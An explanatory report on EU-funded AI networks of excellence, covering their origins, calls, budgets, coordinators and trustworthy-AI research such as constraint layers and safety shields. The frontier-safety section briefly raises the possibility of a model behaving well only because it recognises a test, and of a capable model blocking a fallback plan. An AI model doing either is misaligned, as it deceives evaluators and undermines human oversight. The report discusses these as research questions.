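# EU networks of excellence in AI, from ICT-48 to the Horizon Europe lighthouses

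## What EU networks of excellence in AI are and why they were created

An EU network of excellence in artificial intelligence (AI) is a consortium of universities, research institutes and companies from many countries that the European Union funds to work on a shared research agenda. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has funded two groups of these networks since 2020. The first consisted of TAILOR, ELISE, HumanE-AI-Net and AI4Media, with a fifth project, VISION, to coordinate them. The second includes ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, and sister networks on subjects such as robotics and AI on small devices. According to the Commission's online overview, *Networks of Excellence*, the two groups have cost more than EUR 100 million and brought together over 1,000 researchers and 100 industry organisations.

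The EU funded the networks through its seven-year framework programmes for research. Horizon 2020, the eighth programme, ran from 2014 to 2020 with a budget of EUR 75.6 billion, according to the European Commission's *Ex-post evaluation of Horizon 2020* (2024). Its successor, Horizon Europe, runs from 2021 to 2027 with EUR 93.5 billion, according to the Commission's *What is Horizon Europe?*. Most of Horizon Europe's budget is awarded through competitive calls, as EUbusiness explains. The Commission publishes a description of the work it wants, consortia write proposals, outside experts score them, and the winners sign a grant agreement with start and end dates. Organisations can apply from EU countries and from associated countries, which are outside the EU but pay into the programme.

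### What sets a network apart

The call that produced the first group, H2020-ICT-48-2020 (ICT-48 for short), comes closest to defining an EU network of excellence in AI. In the call, titled *Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres*, the European Commission asked for up to four networks, each headed by leading scientists and devoted to a major scientific or technological challenge. Together they were to become a shared facility, "a virtual laboratory offering access to knowledge and expertise". The members of each network had to agree on a common research agenda and carry it out, exchange staff, set up doctoral programmes with industry, and share what they learned with every academic and industrial AI lab in Europe. They could also give up to a fifth of their grant to outsiders through small calls of their own, a practice known as cascade funding.

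The networks were meant to reach "critical mass", which in the call means enough people working on one problem to make faster progress than the same groups would separately. The Commission did not set a number for this, so it is hard to check whether any network achieved it.

Unlike a network, a single-site institute has its own building, director and payroll, and can hire a scientist for life. A professor who joins a network stays an employee of the home university, keeps the same office and students, and spends part of the working week on the network. A network is quick and cheap to start because the laboratories already exist. However, nobody works for the network itself, and when the grant runs out its members have no common employer to carry on the work.

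The ICT-48 networks had much in common with ordinary research projects. An ordinary Horizon project brings together a handful of partners to work on a defined problem, and ends once it has delivered the reports and software it promised. The networks did that kind of research too, and the Commission funded them through the research and innovation action, a standard grant type also used for ordinary projects. But the call also asked them to change how the research community outside the consortium works, through training, exchanges and a common agenda. "Network of excellence" therefore referred to this purpose and not to a separate legal form. The EU had already funded networks under the same label in the 2000s.

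### The diagnosis of 2018

The European Commission's reasons for wanting such networks date from 2018, when it published the policy communication *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* on 25 April. *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* presents Europe as strong in AI research but weak in private investment. Of the 100 institutions whose AI papers were cited most, 32 were European, 30 American and 15 Chinese. Private investment in AI in 2016 was EUR 2.4 to 3.2 billion in Europe, compared with 6.5 to 9.7 billion in Asia and 12.1 to 18.6 billion in North America. The Commission warned that the EU risked losing its researchers and becoming a consumer of solutions developed by others unless it did more. The communication said little about research centres beyond that the Commission would strengthen them and help them collaborate.

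The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, which followed on 7 December 2018, went further. It described AI investment in the Union as "low and fragmented" compared with the United States and China, and proposed to reach critical mass in research through "tighter networks" of excellence centres. The Commission planned to spend EUR 50 million on these networks in 2020. It defined an AI excellence centre loosely, as a research centre with strong expertise in AI, and wanted the networks to span Europe and include the best teams. These aims can conflict, because the best teams cluster in a few countries.

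The European Commission wrote in the ICT-48 call that Europe had many leading research centres but that "efforts are scattered". This was a plausible description of European research, and many researchers agreed with it, but the call offers little evidence for it. It refers to "fragmented and duplicated efforts" without giving an example or a figure. The widest gap in the Commission's own numbers was in private investment, which a network of university laboratories can do little to close.

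### CLAIRE and ELLIS

Researchers began to organise before the Commission had a plan. Two movements appeared within two months of each other in 2018, and they disagreed about both the problem and how to fix it.

On 24 April, the day before the Commission's communication, a group of researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, published an open letter proposing a European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS). The letter from ELLIS (2018) is more pessimistic than the communication. The Commission counted 32 leading institutions, but the signatories saw only "a few" places in Europe that still competed at the top level, and American companies were constantly trying to recruit the people in them. ELLIS would be an intergovernmental organisation with laboratories at the best academic sites in several countries, modelled on the European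 Molecular Biology Laboratory. Each site might need around EUR 100 million for infrastructure and an annual budget rising to EUR 30 million over ten years. ELLIS would offer permanent posts, and for each country a committee of researchers working in other countries would fill them, to keep standards high and to shield the choice from political pressure among national colleagues.

CLAIRE, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, followed in June with a broader programme. Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek, in *A European Vision for AI*, summed it up as "all of AI, all of Europe" with a human-centred focus. They wanted to include fields that the machine-learning boom had drawn attention away from, such as automated reasoning, planning and knowledge representation. Their model was CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. They proposed a wide network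 of laboratories with regional centres of excellence and a new central hub, which would have computers, robotics laboratories and support staff. Scientists would work at the hub only for limited periods.

Part of the disagreement was scientific. CLAIRE argued that automated reasoning had already given engineers bug-free complex hardware and software, and that combining it with learning was the basis for reliable AI. The ELLIS signatories replied, in a note they later added to their letter, that learning-based methods were driving the current AI revolution and offered the best chance of approaching human-level general intelligence. Progress since then has come overwhelmingly from learning-based systems, which supports ELLIS's view on capability. It does not settle CLAIRE's point about reliability, because a very capable system can still give its users no guarantee about what it will do.

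CLAIRE and ELLIS also disagreed over whether to build a central AI institute. In a white paper of February 2020, the Commission proposed a "lighthouse" centre to coordinate European AI research (Research Professional News, 2020). Holger Hoos, one of CLAIRE's founders, took this as an endorsement. He imagined an institute for up to 800 researchers. In Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for 'Cern of AI'*, Daniela Diaconu, the scientific coordinator of ELLIS, replied that the term AI now covers so many needs that no single organisation could meet them all.

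Even so, the two camps had agreed to endorse each other's proposals, and both feared a brain drain. "There's not going to be anybody left in academia to teach AI," Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi of the University of Milan said in *New artificial intelligence lab aims to keep top minds in Europe* (Kelly and Wallace, 2018). ELLIS became a formal society in December 2018. Its supporters included Amazon, Facebook and Google, although its founders worried about losing researchers to American companies. Bernhard Schölkopf, one of the founders, reasoned that the companies would headhunt anyway and that it was better for them to do so from laboratories in Europe.

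CLAIRE members coordinated four of the five projects that won ICT-48 funding, according to *CLAIRE receives broad mandate and funding for shaping "AI made in Europe"*, a press release from DFKI, a German research centre that helped to found CLAIRE. The fifth, ELISE, grew out of ELLIS. The call funded the networks but not CLAIRE's planned hub or ELLIS's planned permanent posts, the parts of each plan that were meant to last. Both organisations have outlived the first grants. ELLIS now has 47 sites in 19 countries, and CLAIRE has been called CAIRNE since October 2024.

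### Trustworthy AI and frontier AI safety

The Commission and the two movements were initially motivated by competitiveness and talent rather than safety, and they included safety research under the heading of trust. The ICT-48 call describes ethical and trustworthy AI as the "trademark" of AI made in Europe.

The EU's meaning of the term comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel that the Commission appointed. In the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the group defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. Lawful AI complies with the applicable laws, ethical AI respects ethical principles and values, and robust AI holds up both technically and in its social environment. The group then set seven requirements:

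- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and they keep the means to supervise the system and step in.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system is secure and resilient, has a fallback plan for when something goes wrong, and gives accurate, reliable and reproducible results.
- Privacy and data governance: the operator protects personal data, looks after its quality and controls who has access to it.
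- Transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system, know its limits and can get an explanation of its decisions.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to everyone.
- Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits people, future generations included, and does not damage the environment.
- Accountability: somebody answers for the outcomes, auditors can examine the system, and people whom it harms have a way to seek redress.

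Safety and robustness together form one of the seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Safety here has its engineering sense, which is that a system should keep working under stress and fail gracefully. Researchers typically ask whether an attacker can make a car's camera misread a stop sign by putting a sticker on the sign, and whether the designers can prove that no sticker below a certain size will work. In such problems, the task is fixed, the right answer is known, and researchers can specify what the attacker can do.

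Frontier AI safety is research on the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models. It covers dangerous capabilities (helping to build weapons, for instance), goals the developers did not intend, and loss of human control. Researchers typically ask whether a model behaves well in a safety test because it has the aims its developers wanted or because it has recognised the test. Checking its answers against a list of correct ones cannot settle this, and studying the question requires access to models capable enough to detect that they are being tested.

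The two fields overlap. Methods for defending an image classifier can inform the defence of a chatbot, and human oversight matters to both fields. But they can use the same words for different problems. A fallback plan in the sense of the 2019 guidelines depends on the system not blocking the fallback, and frontier safety researchers ask whether a very capable model would block it.

Hoos and colleagues, who were among the people behind the networks, early on listed value alignment, the problem of giving AI systems aims that fit human values, among CLAIRE's research topics. They also wanted a manifesto that would consider the consequences of creating "general, human-level AI". The ICT-48 call did not take this up. Safety appears in it once, in a parenthetical list of examples of trusted AI, alongside explainability, freedom from bias, reliability and verifiability. The European Commission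 describes safe and reliable foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks, as a new priority in the networks' 2024 joint research agenda.

### Safety research capacity

Safety research capacity means the people, institutions, money, tools and shared agenda that let a region keep doing AI safety research after a grant ends. It differs from output because a network can publish hundreds of good papers during a grant and still leave nobody to continue the research afterward.

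Trained people who stay in the field are the slowest part to build. This part has succeeded if the networks' doctoral students and junior researchers still work on safety some years later. Those who move to an American company are hard to classify, because they remain in the field but are lost to Europe. Researchers also need somewhere to work, so institutions count if they employ safety researchers in posts that do not depend on a single project. Continuing funding means enough money from a later EU programme, a national government, a foundation or a company to keep teams together.

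A network's tools and research agenda add to capacity when outsiders use them. A benchmark (a standard test on which researchers compare methods) does so if other laboratories still run it and somebody still maintains it after the project's engineers have left. An agenda does so if funders base calls for proposals on it or groups outside the network take up its problems, but not if only its contributors cite it.

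For each of the five, it is also hard to tell how much of the result is due to EU funding. ELLIS and CLAIRE existed before the first grant, and their members already had laboratories, students and other sources of income. A thriving ELLIS site in 2026 is evidence that the networks worked only to the extent that EU money changed what the site does.

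## The calls, the money and who led each network

The European Commission opened the ICT-48 competition on 9 July 2019 and closed it on 13 November. It had set aside EUR 48 million for the research networks and EUR 2 million for a project to coordinate them, according to *Robotics & AI in H2020*, a set of slides by Huet, deputy head of the Commission's robotics and AI unit. The networks applied for research and innovation actions, which fund research. The coordinating project came under the coordination and support action, which funds networking, events and studies.

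### From ICT-48 to five consortia

Up to four networks could each expect about EUR 12 million, although a consortium could request a different amount. The European Commission set no target for the number of partners, but it wanted scientists "distributed all over Europe", which encouraged large consortia.

The networks had to agree a research agenda, exchange staff and train doctoral students. They also had to demonstrate their progress in practical use cases, bring in industrial research teams and help turn new ideas into businesses. Finally, they had to work with digital innovation hubs (regional centres that help companies adopt digital technology) and put their tools on the AI-on-demand platform (an EU website for sharing AI software and data). Cascade funding was optional and limited to 20%, or EUR 2.4 million for a network with EUR 12 million.

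Applicants also had to show that they already had access to data, computing power, robots and support engineers, so the Commission expected the members to supply many of their own resources.

The coordinating project had the smaller task of organising joint events, handling the logistics of the networks' small-grant calls and spreading good practice among them, so that the four consortia would not duplicate this work. It would also help universities find AI courses suited to master's students outside computing.

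Fourteen consortia applied to become networks and two applied to coordinate them, according to the European Commission's notices on the competition. A network proposal therefore had a two in seven chance if the Commission filled all four places. A call on AI for manufacturing in the same programme drew 73 proposals for a similar sum, EUR 47 million. The difference probably reflects the size of the consortia more than a lack of interest, since many laboratories that might have led separate bids joined a single one.

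More than 130 universities and other organisations asked to join TAILOR, according to *LiU to lead major European AI network* (2020), published by ECIU, an association of European universities. Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University, who led the bid, chose 55 partners from 20 countries. He and his colleagues looked for quality and a broad range of expertise, but also wanted all of Europe represented. Many of the groups they left out became network members outside the core partnership.

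The results came in March 2020. The Commission chose four networks and VISION to share EUR 50 million, as reported in Leiden University's *Major win for CLAIRE in 50 million euro round of "seed funding"* (2020). The phrase "seed funding" reflected a hope that much larger investments would follow. ELISE received the top score of all the proposals in the round, according to Aalto University's *The European Commission offers significant support to Europe's AI excellence*.

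The coordinators were already established and had other funding. Heintz sat on the High-Level Expert Group that had written the EU's definition of trustworthy AI. He also directed the graduate school of WASP, a large Swedish research programme on AI and autonomous systems with more than 250 doctoral students. He named Sweden's investment in WASP as one reason that Linköping could lead a European network. Samuel Kaski, who led ELISE from Aalto University, directed the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence. An EU coordinator signs for the consortium, receives the grant and passes it on to the partners, so institutions that already have administrators and a record of running big projects have an advantage.

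### The call for safe and secure AI

The Commission planned its next networks as "pillars" of a European AI lighthouse, its name for the centre they would form together. Each pillar would specialise in a subject in which Europe might lead the world. The first call for these networks, in 2021, was on safe and secure AI.

The text of the 2021 call is in *European Network of AI Excellence Centres*, an entry in CORDIS, the EU's public database of research projects. Much of it repeats ICT-48, and the main change was that the whole call was now about safety and security. In 2019 a consortium could win without doing any safety research, because safety was one example of trusted AI, which was only part of one of the four technical areas on offer.

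The Commission asked for systems that are "safe-by-design and secure-by-design", meaning that engineers deal with hazards and attacks while building a system and do not patch them afterwards. It wanted AI researchers to work with safety engineers and cybersecurity specialists, and to contribute to standards and certification. It listed three topics:

- Technical robustness and safety, including standard ways of measuring how robust a system is.
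- Techniques and infrastructure that preserve privacy.
- Human agency and oversight, including explanations that help people to detect harm, prevent it or recover from it.

These topics closely follow three of the seven requirements in the expert group's 2019 guidelines. The Commission had turned part of its definition of trustworthy AI into a research programme, and it again understood safety in the engineering sense. General-purpose models and loss of control do not appear in the call, which dates from the year before ChatGPT's release. The list of topics was open-ended, so a network could add those two subjects later, but applicants had no particular reason to build a bid around them.

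ICT-48 required doctoral programmes with industry and aimed to keep graduates in Europe. In the 2021 call, the Commission dropped this requirement but still asked for exchanges and support for scientific careers. It kept the 20% limit on cascade funding for small grants and added a cap of EUR 60,000 for each recipient over the whole project. On an EU grant of EUR 7.5 million, the two limits would allow 25 grants of the maximum size.

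ELSA won this competition. The CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken coordinated the network, and Mario Fritz, who works there on machine learning and security, was its lead scientist. A cybersecurity institute suited the call because security researchers are used to specifying what an attacker can do before judging a defence, and the Commission had asked for that kind of expertise.

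### Robotics, next generation AI and technology readiness

A parallel call in 2021 covered robots with some intelligence or autonomy, which had also been one of the four technical areas in ICT-48. In CORDIS's *European Network of Excellence Centres in Robotics (RIA)*, the Commission repeated the limits on cascade funding and invited researchers to involve trade unions, civil society and social scientists. The call dealt with safety in the broad sense, through questions of trust, discrimination and how people interact with machines. The winning network was euROBIN, coordinated by the German Aerospace Center.

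In 2022 the Commission issued a wider call, "Expanding the European AI lighthouse", with "Next Generation AI" as its first topic. Applicants could propose new algorithms, new architectures or hybrids of AI methods, as long as they complemented the existing networks. According to CORDIS's *European Network of AI Excellence Centres*, the Commission wanted qualities such as robustness, verifiability and "graceful degradation", as well as research on performance guarantees. A safety researcher would want all of these too, but the Commission presented them, alongside accuracy and versatility, as ways to improve technical performance. Three networks came out of the call: dAIEDGE, on AI that runs on local devices; ELIAS, on sustainability; and ENFIELD, on trustworthy and energy-efficient AI.

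All three Horizon Europe calls included a target, absent from ICT-48, for networks to reach technology readiness level (TRL) 4 to 5 by the end of the project. The TRL scale runs from 1, where researchers have observed a basic principle, to 9, where a finished system works in normal operation. At level 3 a team has an experimental proof of concept. At level 4 it has validated the technology in a laboratory, and at level 5 in an environment similar to the one where people will use it.

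One example is a robustness certificate, a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an image will not change a classifier's answer. A theorem and a trial on a small set of images might reach level 3. To reach level 4, the team would have to build the method into working image-recognition software and validate it in the laboratory. Level 5 would require testing it in realistic driving conditions, with ordinary camera noise, bad weather and limits on computing time.

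To meet the target, basic researchers therefore had to take some of their results well past publication. ELSA planned for this with six use cases, including health, autonomous driving and cybersecurity, according to CORDIS. This work benefits safety, since many guarantees that hold in a theorem are too weak or too slow to help in practice. But a network must also pay for engineers, data and test equipment with money it could otherwise spend on theory.

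TRL is also a poor measure for some safety research. Showing that a popular defence does not work, or that a model behaves differently when it detects a test, is an important result but produces no technology to validate. In the 2022 call, the Commission asked for foundational research and new paradigms and still set a target of TRL 4 to 5. A whole network can do both, since some groups can prove theorems while others build demonstrators, but the target gave applicants a reason to choose problems that would lead to a demonstrator within a few years.

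### Budgets, dates and coordinators

The four ICT-48 networks had almost identical budgets, close to the suggested maximum. The later networks differed more.

| Network | Call | Coordinator and lead scientist | Public money (EUR million) | Dates | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAILOR | ICT-48 | Linköping University, Fredrik Heintz | about 12 from the EU | Sept 2020 to Aug 2024 | 55 partners when selected |
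| ELISE | ICT-48 | Aalto University, Samuel Kaski | 11.98 from the EU | Sept 2020 to Aug 2024 | 30 |
| HumanE-AI-Net | ICT-48 | DFKI, Paul Lukowicz | 12.00 from the EU | Sept 2020 to Aug 2024 | 60 |
| AI4Media | ICT-48 | Centre for Research and Technology Hellas, Yiannis Kompatsiaris | about 12 from the EU | – | – |
| VISION | ICT-48 (coordination) | Leiden University, Holger Hoos | about 2 from the EU | – | – |
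| ELSA | 2021, safe and secure AI | CISPA, Mario Fritz | about 7.5 from the EU, 2.5 from the UK and Switzerland | Sept 2022 to Aug 2026 | 26 founding members |
| dAIEDGE | 2022, next generation AI | DFKI | 10.75 from the EU | Sept 2023 to Aug 2026 | 30 |
| euROBIN, ELIAS and ENFIELD | 2021, robotics (euROBIN); 2022, next generation AI (ELIAS, ENFIELD) | German Aerospace Center; University of Trento; Norwegian University of Science and Technology | over 31 together (estimate) | – | – |

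The estimate in the last row comes from subtraction. The European Commission puts its total investment in the networks at over EUR 100 million. The ICT-48 projects account for about 50 million of this, ELSA for 7.5 million and dAIEDGE for 10.75 million, which leaves more than 31 million for the other three. ELSA, the only network whose call was entirely about safety and security, therefore received at most 7.5% of the total. This share understates the EU's spending on trustworthy AI, because TAILOR also worked on that subject.

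CORDIS records a total cost of EUR 12,135,769 for HumanE-AI-Net and an EU contribution of EUR 11,996,875, so the EU paid nearly all of the recorded cost. That total excludes the laboratories, salaries and equipment that members already had. TAILOR had the same start and end dates as HumanE-AI-Net, according to *TAILOR*, a project record at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel.

ELISE ran longer than its members had planned. *European Learning and Intelligent Systems Excellence*, a page by CIIRC CTU, a partner institute in Prague, gives August 2023 as the end date. *ELISE WP6 T31302 GA951847*, a record from the coordinator, Aalto University, shows the work continuing until 31 August 2024.

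The size of each network depends on which organisations are counted. CORDIS's *Making Europe competitive in AI technology* lists a coordinator and 29 participants for ELISE, but describes the network as built on 105 organisations. The larger number includes groups that supported the network but were not part of the grant. Some of the 30 are linked third parties, which are legally tied to a full member and do part of its work without signing the grant agreement. TAILOR has 55 partners, or 59 with linked bodies included, as in CORDIS's *AI systems made safe, transparent and reliable*. CORDIS lists 60 organisations for HumanE-AI-Net, a few of which left before the end.

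The EU funded 19 of ELSA's 26 founding members, all in EU countries, including four Italian universities linked to a national computing consortium. The other seven were in the UK and Switzerland, among them the University of Oxford, ETH Zurich and the chip company NVIDIA. Neither country was associated with Horizon Europe when ELSA began, so their organisations took part as partners that did not sign the EU grant agreement. The two countries provided a further EUR 2.5 million, according to ELLIS's *10 million euros of funding for the development of the virtual center* (2022).

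### What each partner could buy

If each network's funding were divided equally among its members, TAILOR's EUR 12 million would give each of its 55 partners about EUR 55,000 a year over four years, and HumanE-AI-Net's members would get about EUR 50,000 a year each. ELSA's combined EUR 10 million would give each of its 26 members about EUR 128,000 a year over the three years originally planned. The figure for dAIEDGE would be about EUR 119,000 a year.

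Roughly a fifth of this money goes on overheads such as buildings and administration, because EU rules give partners a flat 25% on top of most of their direct costs. After overheads, an equal split would leave each TAILOR partner about EUR 44,000 a year and each ELSA partner about EUR 103,000.

A doctoral researcher in western Europe might cost the employer roughly EUR 50,000 a year and a postdoctoral researcher EUR 75,000, though costs vary a lot from country to country. At those rates, an equal share of TAILOR would pay for one doctoral researcher for ten or eleven months of each year, or one postdoctoral researcher for seven. An equal share of ELSA would pay for two full-time doctoral researchers, or for one postdoctoral researcher and a doctoral researcher at about half time. Travel, computing, meetings and cascade funding would leave less for salaries in both networks.

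The two networks were much closer in total size, with annual budgets of about EUR 3 million for TAILOR and EUR 3.3 million for ELSA. On the same assumptions, these would pay for 32 and 36 postdoctoral researchers. TAILOR divided its budget among twice as many organisations. TAILOR as a whole cost about a tenth as much per year as the founders of ELLIS had wanted for a single site.

The partners did not share the money equally, so an equal split is only an illustration. According to CORDIS's *A network of excellence for distributed, trustworthy, efficient and scalable AI*, dAIEDGE's coordinator, DFKI, was to receive EUR 2.72 million, a quarter of the grant. The Université Côte d'Azur, a linked third party, was to receive EUR 51,945 for all three years. At the assumed costs, and after overheads, that would pay one doctoral researcher for about ten months. A coordinator's share can include management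 and other common expenses, so DFKI did not necessarily have fifty times as much money for research as the university.

Partners' shares of the funding varied similarly in the older networks. CIIRC CTU received EUR 1.1 million from ELISE, nearly three times an equal share. The Italian research institute FBK received EUR 210,000 from HumanE-AI-Net, or a little over EUR 50,000 a year, which was very close to an equal share.

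The money could pay for a doctoral student, a few visits and a professor's time at meetings. This might be enough to connect a laboratory that already worked on trustworthy AI with others, but it was a weak way to build a new team. A partner with only one researcher on the project would have difficulty continuing the work if that person left, and a small laboratory hoping to enter the field would still need another funder. The Commission wanted the same grants to achieve both critical mass and broad European participation, but the larger the consortium, the more critical mass depended on money from elsewhere.

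### ELSA's extra year

ELSA started on 1 September 2022 and was due to end in August 2025. In June 2025 CISPA announced that the Commission had extended it by twelve months, to 31 August 2026. Engel (2025), in *European research network of excellence "ELSA" extended until August 2026*, attributes the extension to the network's results and says its members would continue work that includes research on large language models and advice to the EU's AI Office. The announcement doesn't mention new funding.

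ELSA's extension to a fourth year most probably brought no extra EU money. An EU grant agreement sets a maximum contribution at the start, and an extension usually moves the end date without raising that maximum. Projects often have money left at their planned end because hiring takes longer than expected and doctoral students start late. A fourth year would let ELSA's members spend what remained and let some of those students get closer to finishing.

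Spread over four years, the original EUR 10 million comes to about EUR 96,000 a year for each founding member, down from EUR 128,000. ELSA also took in fifteen new members in 2025, increasing its membership by more than half, but the number of researchers it could employ still depended on the size of the grant.

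## Trustworthy-AI research in the four Horizon 2020 networks

The four ICT-48 research networks all worked on trustworthy AI, but they started from different ideas of what AI systems lacked. TAILOR's researchers wanted to add logical reasoning to machine learning, while ELISE concentrated on machine learning itself. HumanE-AI-Net studied how people and AI systems work together, and AI4Media built tools for journalists and the media industry. All four drew up their plans in 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT.

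### TAILOR: learning combined with reasoning

TAILOR's central claim was that AI can be trustworthy only if it combines learning, reasoning and optimisation. Learning finds patterns in examples, reasoning draws conclusions from written rules, and optimisation searches for the best choice the rules allow. According to CORDIS's *Foundations of Trustworthy AI*, which covers the network's first eighteen months, part of the distrust of AI came from "the massive use of black-box methods relying only on data". A radiologist who gets a diagnosis from such a system cannot follow how it reached its answer.

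Training usually rewards a neural network for being right on average. If a network breaks a rule in one case out of a hundred, its average score barely drops, and nothing in the finished network prevents it from breaking the rule again. Engineers also cannot look up the rule in the network, because it stores what it has learned as millions of numbers rather than as statements.

Research on driving offers some evidence for this. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) added formal requirements to a dataset of road scenes, for instance that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. State-of-the-art vision networks often violated these requirements, and networks that used them performed better, so data alone did not teach the rules reliably. This falls short of TAILOR's claim that trustworthy AI always needs explicit reasoning, since a larger network with more data might break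 fewer rules, although it would still not be guaranteed to follow them all.

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, built such a guarantee into the network. TAILOR partly funded one of the five researchers. Their method replaces the network's last layer, which turns its internal calculations into an answer. An ordinary last layer often estimates the probability of each label separately, which can produce contradictions. For example, a network might give a photograph a 70% probability of showing a cat and a 40% probability of showing an animal. If it accepts every label above 50%, it will apply the label "cat" but not "animal", even though all cats are animals.

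The new layer considers complete sets of labels instead. It calculates the probability of a set of labels *y* for an input *x* as

p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here *q* is the probability the network has learned to assign to the whole set, and *c* is 1 if the set obeys the rules and 0 otherwise. *Z* is the sum of *q* × *c* over all possible sets, and dividing by it makes the final probabilities add up to 100%.

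In the example, if the two labels are independent, "cat but not animal" starts with a probability of 42%. The rule "every cat is an animal" reduces this to zero. The other three combinations, "cat and animal" (28%), "animal but not cat" (12%) and "neither" (18%), add up to 58%. Dividing each by 0.58 gives 48%, 21% and 31%, so the network's answer is now "cat and animal". The example combines all three of TAILOR's ingredients, because the network learns *q*, *c* comes from logic, and choosing the most probable permitted answer is a small optimisation problem.

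A hundred labels would have too many combinations to list, so Ahmed and colleagues translate the rules into a circuit, a graph of additions and multiplications that computes *Z* without listing them. They tried the layer on several tasks, including finding the easiest route across a map from the computer game Warcraft. Ordinary networks often marked squares that did not connect into a path, and adding a penalty for broken paths during training did not guarantee valid ones. The new layer always produced a valid path and was more accurate than competing methods.

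The guarantee covers only how the labels relate to each other, so a network that mislabels a dog as a cat still satisfies the rule that cats are animals. Somebody also has to write the rules, and many things people want from an AI system, such as not misleading its user, are very hard to express as a formula over labels.

A newer method handles larger problems. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) introduces a layer that deals with one variable at a time instead of reweighting all the combinations. It shifts the network's probabilities just far enough to make a permitted value the most likely one. On Warcraft maps of 30 by 30 squares, CASPER gave valid paths every time. Exact methods ran out of time, and approximate methods finished but gave valid paths less than 7% of the time. On Sudoku puzzles, CASPER got 66% of boards right, compared with 25% for the best scalable alternative.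 Its answers always obey the rules, so the remaining boards, about a third, were valid but wrong.

### From checking labels to checking actions

Rules can restrict what a system does as well as how it labels things. In related research at KU Leuven, Yang, Marra and colleagues (*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, 2023) added a shield to agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. The shield is a small logic program that estimates how safe each possible action is and makes the dangerous ones less likely.

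In one of their examples, a car's sensors report an 80% chance of an obstacle ahead, and accelerating into an obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time. The chance that accelerating is safe is therefore 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. The shield multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each action by the chance that the action is safe, then rescales the results so that they add to 100%. Without the shield, the agent in the example would accelerate half the time. If all its other actions were perfectly safe, the shield would cut this to 22%.

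Yang and colleagues tested the method in two grid games and a car-racing simulation, with five training runs for each setting. Shielded agents broke the safety rules about half as often as agents that ignored safety, and earned slightly higher rewards. The shield also worked with imperfect sensors, which is a practical advance on older shields. Those classify every action as either safe or unsafe, so they must treat a 60% chance of fire as certain.

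But violations continued, partly because the shield mainly checked the next step. A car can accelerate safely now and still be going too fast to stop at the next corner. Looking further ahead helped, but going from one step to four increased the compiled logic program from 116 to 373,676 units. Each evaluation then took 27 seconds instead of a hundredth of a second, which is too slow for driving.

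A newer method from the same university largely avoids this drawback. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) apply the shield to whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next intersection. The agent learns from experience how likely each manoeuvre is to end safely. On the larger of two simulated city maps, an agent that had learned these estimates beforehand almost never broke the rules. An agent that learned them as it went committed 87% fewer violations than one that chose between the same manoeuvres without a shield. However, the experiments assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors. The shield is also meant to check what the agent learns, but it now relies on learned estimates to look further ahead, and these can be wrong.

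### The Handbook of Trustworthy AI

One of TAILOR's five basic research programmes covered six dimensions of trustworthy AI: explainability, safety, fairness, accountability, privacy and sustainability. Its researchers also wrote the *Handbook on Trustworthy AI*, an online encyclopaedia of the field's main terms. The network scheduled a first version for its 22nd month, in mid-2022, and a second for its 46th, in mid-2024.

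The handbook was meant to give researchers a common vocabulary. Francesca Pratesi of the National Research Council of Italy, who worked on it, saw "a certain lack of a common ground in both terms and definitions" (quoted in CORDIS's *Paving the way for AI we can trust*). Some of the dimensions, such as privacy, already had well-established definitions, while explainability and sustainability were newer. The handbook builds on existing classifications where possible and arranges the concepts under each dimension in a hierarchy. It has summaries and examples for beginners and reading lists for specialists, who could also ask to contribute.

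A shared vocabulary is useful to safety researchers, who often misunderstand each other. For example, a system may be "private" to a cryptographer but not to a lawyer, if the cryptographer means that nobody can reconstruct the training data and the lawyer means that the operator has permission to use it.

The six dimensions are close to the seven requirements in the EU's 2019 guidelines but leave out human agency and oversight, which was closer to the work of HumanE-AI-Net.

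### ELISE: machine learning first

ELISE started from machine learning because it was the most prominent method in AI, but the network was open to other forms of reasoning. According to its CORDIS project description, ELISE sought explainable and trustworthy results, with attention to data safety and security. Its main goal was to make Europe competitive.

ELISE relied on the structure ELLIS had already built. ELLIS groups leading scientists, called fellows, into research programmes on themes such as robust machine learning. ELISE supported a fellows programme of this kind, along with workshops and schemes for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. It therefore set less of a common scientific direction than TAILOR and gave individual scientists more freedom to choose their problems.

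This approach suited a fast-moving field, because a machine-learning group free to pursue whatever seems most promising can turn to a new kind of model within months, without asking a consortium to revise its theory of trustworthy AI. The approach also makes it hard to isolate what the network itself contributed. ELISE's supporters held 60 grants from the European Research Council, which funds individual scientists. At a typical EUR 1.5 to 2.5 million each, those grants would be worth roughly eight to twelve times as much as the ELISE grant.

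A paper on robustness from an ELISE laboratory therefore probably had other, larger sources of funding. The European Commission lists more robust machine learning among the achievements of the first four networks but does not describe the result or attribute it to any one of them. The case for ELISE as a safety project rests more on the people it connected than on any particular method.

### HumanE-AI-Net: people and AI working together

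HumanE-AI-Net's researchers were interested in the person using the system. According to AI4Europe's page *Europe's Network of AI Excellence Centres* on the AI-on-demand platform, the network's members came from AI, human-computer interaction and the cognitive, social and complexity sciences. They wanted AI systems that could "understand" people, adapt to complicated real-world surroundings and behave appropriately in social settings.

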